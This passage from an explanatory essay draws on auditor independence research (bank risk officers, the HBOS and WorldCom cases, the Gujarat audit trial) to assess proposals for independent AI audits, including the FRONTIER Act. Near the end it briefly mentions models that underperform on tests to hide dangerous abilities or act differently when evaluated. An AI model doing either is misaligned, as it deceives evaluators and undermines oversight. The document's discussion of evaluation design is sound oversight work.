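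The same auditors were less consistent when recommending for or against the investment. Those in a training post were more favourable to it, as expected, but auditors also, unexpectedly, gave more favourable recommendations to the committee than to management. *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships* (Chacko, 2020) found no significant differences between trainees and career auditors, or between reporting lines, when auditors rated fraud risks and the controls against them.

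There is fairly good, though not unanimous, evidence that auditors soften their judgements when they hope for a management job. Evidence that reporting to the board corrects the problem is weak. If a lab told its safety team to report to the board but let the executives who want to release the model decide the team's pay and promotions, it might get milder reports than before.

### Measuring a risk officer's power

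A bank's chief risk officer estimates how much the bank could lose and tries to stop it from taking too much risk. Traders and executives often earn bonuses for short-term profits, so they may like bets that usually pay a little but rarely lose a huge amount. A risk officer who objects to such a bet will look wrong in most years, much like an AI evaluator who warns of a rare catastrophe.

Banks can appoint a risk officer to satisfy regulators and then ignore that person, so Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried to measure how much power risk officers had in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. Their study, published in the Journal of Finance in 2013, covered 72 listed US banking groups that held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They used company filings to build a six-part index. Four parts covered whether the bank had a risk officer, whether that person was an executive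 officer, whether he or she was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance, and whether the committee met more often than those at other banks.

The pay measure is rough because companies have to publish the pay of only their five top earners. For officers who earned less, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed a salary just below the fifth-highest. The index also relies on formal signs of status, and a well-paid officer may still be ignored.

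In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so when the financial crisis came, differences in the index reflected the officer's rank and pay, and the board. In 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid people at fewer than half of the banks.

Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli also measured how far each bank's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. During the crisis, these falls were about 11% smaller for a bank one standard deviation higher on the index. From 1995 to 2010, the typical fall on those days was 4.7%, and the same difference in the index was associated with a fall of roughly 4.1% to 4.4%, depending on the method.

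It is less clear what the risk officers prevented. Banks with a higher index seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the difference was no longer significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks.

They also tried to separate the officer's pay from the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were associated mainly with better-paid risk officers, while fewer bad loans and smaller share price falls were associated mainly with experienced, active risk committees. When they compared each bank with itself at other times over the longer period, neither measure on its own was clearly related to risk. A lab that adopted only the higher pay might therefore miss much of the benefit.

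Outside the crisis, banks with a higher index had no better share returns than others, so shareholders had little reason to value a strong risk officer until something went wrong.

### Why cautious banks complicate the result

A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and appoint a powerful risk officer. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and their shares fall 3% on bad days, while the others are aggressive and their shares fall 6%, regardless of how powerful their risk officers are. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the aggressive ones appoint a powerful officer, shares will fall 3.6% on average at banks with one and 5.4% at banks without one. Powerful officers will appear to reduce the losses by a third, even though they have no effect.

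Ellul and Yerramilli found signs that banks do have lasting cultures of this kind. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. But selection can also hide a real benefit of having a strong risk officer, because banks that plan to take large risks need one more. Banks with less capital and more derivatives trading tended to have a higher index.

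Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time to allow for lasting differences in culture, and risk was still lower after the index rose. But a bank might have become more cautious and appointed a stronger officer as part of the same change, so they ran another test. Many banks strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, and the researchers used the average increase among other banks of similar size to predict each bank's own index in later years. This prediction does not depend directly on the bank's own change of attitude, and a higher predicted index still went with lower risk.

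The test is valid only if what similar banks did in 1998 to 2000 affected a bank's later risk solely through its risk function. That is plausible but not certain, because banks of similar size share regulators and lines of business. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result, but accepted that both explanations probably matter. Outsiders who see an AI company with a powerful safety team and few accidents should be similarly unsure how much the team contributed.

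### Paul Moore and Cynthia Cooper

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank. He oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, and reported to the bank's finance chief, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*. Moore says he warned that HBOS was "going too fast" and that its aggressive sales and lending endangered customers and financial stability.

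Moore says the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004 after Moore presented his research to the audit committee and the board, according to The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back*. The bank said it had made Moore redundant in a restructuring and replaced him with a banker of 20 years' experience who reported directly to the chief executive, according to the BBC. Moore replied that regulators required banks to have someone in his post, so it could not have been redundant.

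*FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* reports that KPMG examined the dismissal for the FSA in 2005 and did not support Moore's account. KPMG was also HBOS's outside auditor. Moore's allegations became widely known only in February 2009, after the government had put billions into HBOS and Lloyds TSB had taken it over. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned. The collapse makes a warning about fast growth look wise, but it does not show why Moore lost his job.

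In spring 2002, Cynthia Cooper's internal audit team at WorldCom, an American telephone company, found that the company had recorded ordinary running costs as investments. A company subtracts running costs from profit at once but spreads the cost of investments over several years, so this made WorldCom look much more profitable. The company announced in June that internal audit had found $3.1 billion of costs recorded this way in 2001 and $0.8 billion in early 2002, according to NYU Stern's *Compensation and Governance at WorldCom* (2002).

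Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, had directed the fraud and asked Cooper to postpone her audit. She went instead to Max Bobbitt, the chair of the board's audit committee. The committee gave Sullivan a chance to justify the entries. He could not, and WorldCom fired him. Richard Chambers, a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, wrote for AuditBoard that the case proved what a brave audit team reporting to an audit committee could do.

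| | Moore at HBOS | Cooper at WorldCom |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | The bank was growing dangerously fast | The company had broken accounting rules |
| Evidence | A judgement about what might happen | Entries that other accountants could check |
| What the reviewer could do | Object before the losses, without proving that anyone had broken a rule | Prove the case within weeks |
| What the reviewer could not do | Prove that the losses would come | Prevent false profits that WorldCom had already published |
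| Who lost their job | Moore | The finance chief |

Moore says he reached the audit committee too, so access to the board cannot explain the different outcomes. Bobbitt's committee could accept Cooper's finding by removing one executive, but HBOS's directors could accept Moore's only by slowing a strategy they had backed, to prevent losses that had not yet happened. A second opinion from KPMG, which had recently replaced Arthur Andersen as WorldCom's auditor, also helped Cooper. KPMG had never approved the false accounts, so it had no earlier judgement to defend.

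An AI evaluator who discovers that colleagues have misreported a test is in roughly Cooper's position, because the records can settle the matter. An evaluator who accepts every test result but thinks the company's risk rating is too low is in roughly Moore's position, and will probably have to persuade directors who already want to release the model.

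## Auditors chosen and paid by someone else: the Gujarat experiment and AI proposals

Rating agencies, audit firms and internal auditors get their income from the companies they judge. In 2009 four economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat began a two-year trial that ended this arrangement for some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had a second team repeat some of the auditors' measurements. False reports fell sharply. AI policy researchers and members of Congress have since proposed new rules for AI evaluators, but none yet copies the whole Gujarat reform.

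### How factories bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 factories. Since 1996, those with high pollution potential have had to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system ordinarily worked. A factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the factory and the board.

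The board, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant, and some reports were said to sell for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

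### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, about nine in ten of them in textiles. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
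- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same methods. Near the end of the second year, they also made surprise visits to factories under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The board never saw the colleges' readings from the ordinary group, and those readings did not affect anyone's pay.

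### False reports and pollution

Under the ordinary system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys), auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The table shows how many particulate readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
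|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Clustering alone would not prove that auditors were dishonest, because factories might clean up just enough to pass. But the colleges' readings did not cluster in the same way. The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no reason to make a clean client look dirtier, so some of the false readings were probably narrow passes that auditors wrote down to save the cost of taking a measurement.

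Across all the pollutants, auditors under the ordinary system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to about 5%.

The reform did not work simply by attracting more honest audit firms. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed factory than at an ordinary one. Most studies of analysts and auditors struggle to separate pressure from selection, but this one could compare the same firms under different incentives. Comparing these firms' readings directly with the colleges' gives weaker evidence, because there were far fewer such pairs and the improvement could be due to chance. A firm might also have sent its more careful staff to the factories where a college could check their work.

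About six months after the last audits, average pollution readings were also lower at reformed factories than in the ordinary group, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group make the overall effect look larger, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

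The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where the board was likely to take severe action. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a factory's power made up fewer than 10% of the board's responses when the factory exceeded the limit by up to half, but more than 70% when its readings were above ten times the limit. An AI company might similarly ignore an honest warning if it expects no consequences.

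### Which parts of the reform worked

The researchers randomised the first three parts of the reform together, so the trial cannot show how much each one achieved. They thought the parts depended on one another. Without repeat checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent their readings. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checks. And an auditor assigned at random would still cut corners if the fee did not cover the work.

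Pay for accuracy started a year after the other reforms, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Pollution readings reported at factories in the reformed system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, while readings under the ordinary system did not jump. But every auditor in the reformed system got the new pay at the same time, so another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

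Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that the results might fade over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

### Brundage's plan for auditing AI companies

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported its launch in January. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published at the same time, set out how such audits might work.

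They say that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated problems in other industries, and that payment should never depend on the result. Even a fixed fee leaves an auditor worrying about the next contract. They want progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors, but do not recommend one because there is so little evidence about which would work.

They are more definite about who should check the auditors: they want an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the board that inspects American audit firms. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials from poor auditors. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, much as the colleges did in Gujarat.

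The plan would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. Other team members would only have to disclose their shares, because excluding every expert who owns some might leave too few. The plan also calls for cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and AI companies. If a long wait would exclude too many people, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's leadership.

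Auditors should also avoid depending too much on one client. Rules in other fields often set the warning level at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from a single client. An AI auditor with clients of equal size would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many leading AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher.

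AVERI has possible conflicts of interest too. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and its donors included employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company. Contributors to the paper included staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became compulsory. But these donors and contributors also have reasons to want strict audits. Brundage said the lab employees who donated wanted more accountability.

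### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed making audits compulsory by requiring large AI developers to hire "independent verification organizations" licensed by the director of a federal AI standards centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Illinois legislators had just passed their own bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits (IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes both bills). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry objected to what one critic called the federal draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

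On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill based on part of the draft (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards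 were adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw the report.

The Commerce Department would license the verifiers and write rules on their independence. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the catastrophic risk from models the verifier had approved was not kept acceptably low. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. This exception would give verifiers a reason to put unwelcome findings in writing, but it might also encourage them to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves. A lenient verifier could also keep its licence for years if nothing went visibly wrong.

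The bill would shield licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Brundage and colleagues worry that a company might sue an auditor whose honest criticism hurt its sales or share price. The bill's immunity clause does not expressly cover such a lawsuit, so it protects verifiers more clearly when they miss a danger than when they report one.

The developer would still choose its verifier, and the bill's section on verification does not stop it from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient licensed one. The government could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding, but the bill does not require the government to repeat a random share of assessments or to use a different verifier. Checks on verifiers would therefore be less predictable than checks on auditors were in the Gujarat trial.

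In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill because it would create a market for independent verification. Fathom, which Freedman runs, wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results and can keep improving their methods. Gujarat's auditors also competed and could lose their certification, but competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. AI verifiers would be fewer and better known, which might make them more careful of their reputations. Duflo and colleagues thought reputation worked better in concentrated markets, though they noted that it had not been enough to keep American auditors and rating agencies reliable.

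### A levy, a common fund or an insurer

Brundage and colleagues mention other ways to pay AI auditors, including an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They present these as options for research and don't work out any of them in detail. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to fund a public register of developers.

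A levy could be small. A developer at the bill's spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI. Half a percent of that would pay for about 33 evaluators at $503,000 each, the top salary METR has advertised. If an industry body controlled the money, though, evaluators might still worry about offending the companies behind it. A government fund would avoid that problem but could make evaluators reluctant to contradict the government. Brundage and colleagues suggest their oversight body should have several sources of money and a board appointed by several governments.

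They consider insurers a natural choice to pay auditors because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. This incentive works best for losses the insurer would have to cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the insurer has a financial reason to care about only 1% of the damage. It might therefore pay for careful work on ordinary accidents but spend much less on studying the worst ones.

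| | Who appoints | Who pays | Who accredits | Who checks the work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary | Factory | Factory | Pollution board | Board, with little real review | Existing system at the time of the trial |
| Gujarat, reformed | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Pollution board | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Two-year trial |
| Brundage and colleagues | Not settled | Not settled | New accreditation programme | "Auditor of auditors" | Proposal |
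| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer | No licence required | No routine repeat audit | Bill in committee in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Developer, from licensed bodies | Probably the developer | Commerce Department | Commerce Department can order a repeat | Same bill |

### Checking a judgement about catastrophe

The colleges in Gujarat could remeasure a chimney's emissions within days. If an AI evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, a second team can't measure the true figure, but it can repeat parts of the work behind the estimate, such as rescoring a sample of test results or rerunning a staff survey with fairer questions.

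A second team could also repeat the whole judgement without knowing the first team's answer. This would stop it from copying the first team, but the two teams could still agree and both be wrong. Suppose a model is dangerous and each team has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that flawed test data misleads both teams, and other, independent mistakes bring each team's total chance of missing the danger to 20%, both will miss it about 11% of the time. Brundage and colleagues warn that a model may deliberately do badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability, which could fool both teams.

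Blind repeats might be more useful for detecting bias. If company-chosen evaluators regularly reported lower risk than assigned evaluators did for the same models, incentives would be a likely cause. Comparing federal and state bank examiners revealed a large difference of this kind. But AI companies may produce too few assessments for a quick answer. Even if the effect were as large as in Gujarat, with false reassurance falling from 29% to 5%, researchers would need about 70 assessments, half under each system, to detect it reliably. Four companies each producing two a year would take almost nine years. The researchers would also have to know which reassurances were false.

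Planting a known fault lets a regulator check an evaluator's report against a known answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which an employer secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could give AI evaluators a copy of a model trained to misbehave in certain situations, or a set of test records with some failures removed. An evaluator who reported none of several obvious faults would be either careless or unwilling to give bad news. To tell which, the regulator could check whether the evaluator's private notes mention the faults.

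Planted faults test only the kinds of problem that someone already knows how to create, and evaluators may search harder if they expect a planted fault. A company that helped to plant a fault could also warn the evaluator. An evaluator who reliably finds missing records may still be poor at judging what complete records imply about the risk of catastrophe. Paying evaluators for finding planted faults could draw their attention away from that harder question.

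Companies can also behave better when they know an inspection is coming. Factories in Gujarat knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls that day, so the colleges' visits were unannounced. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during official tests than on the road. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem" in AI, where evaluations must allow for possible deception. To solve it, the second team would need to repeat the test on the version of the model that customers or the company's own staff use, rather than the version the company had prepared for evaluators.

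### Few qualified people, and less familiar ones

Random assignment works best with many possible auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more volunteered for the reformed system than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the main organisations specialising in outside safety assessment of the most advanced AI probably have only a few hundred full-time staff in total. After excluding evaluators with a conflict of interest or the wrong expertise, a regulator might have just one or two candidates for a job, and the company could easily guess which one it would get.

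Freedman and Hadfield argue that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the expertise needed for independent evaluation, but that nobody requires or rewards it. The Gujarat experiment partly supports this view, since certified auditors were keen to join when the fee covered the work. But METR has struggled to fill its well-paid jobs, so more money may not produce qualified AI evaluators quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

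An assigned evaluator may also know a company's systems less well than one that has worked with the company for years. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client. A factory in the reformed system could not dismiss its auditor, and a longer assignment could preserve that protection. But it would also give the evaluator more time to make friends at the company. Unfamiliarity might be a minor problem at OpenAI, because four outside organisations already have agreements to work there, but it would be more serious at a company that had never let an evaluator in.

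Random assignment does not stop a company from offering an evaluator a job later. The Gujarat trial compared audit firms' reports and did not follow individual auditors' careers. An AI evaluator whose employer no longer needed a lab's approval might still hope to work at that lab or have a manager who disliked alarming reports.
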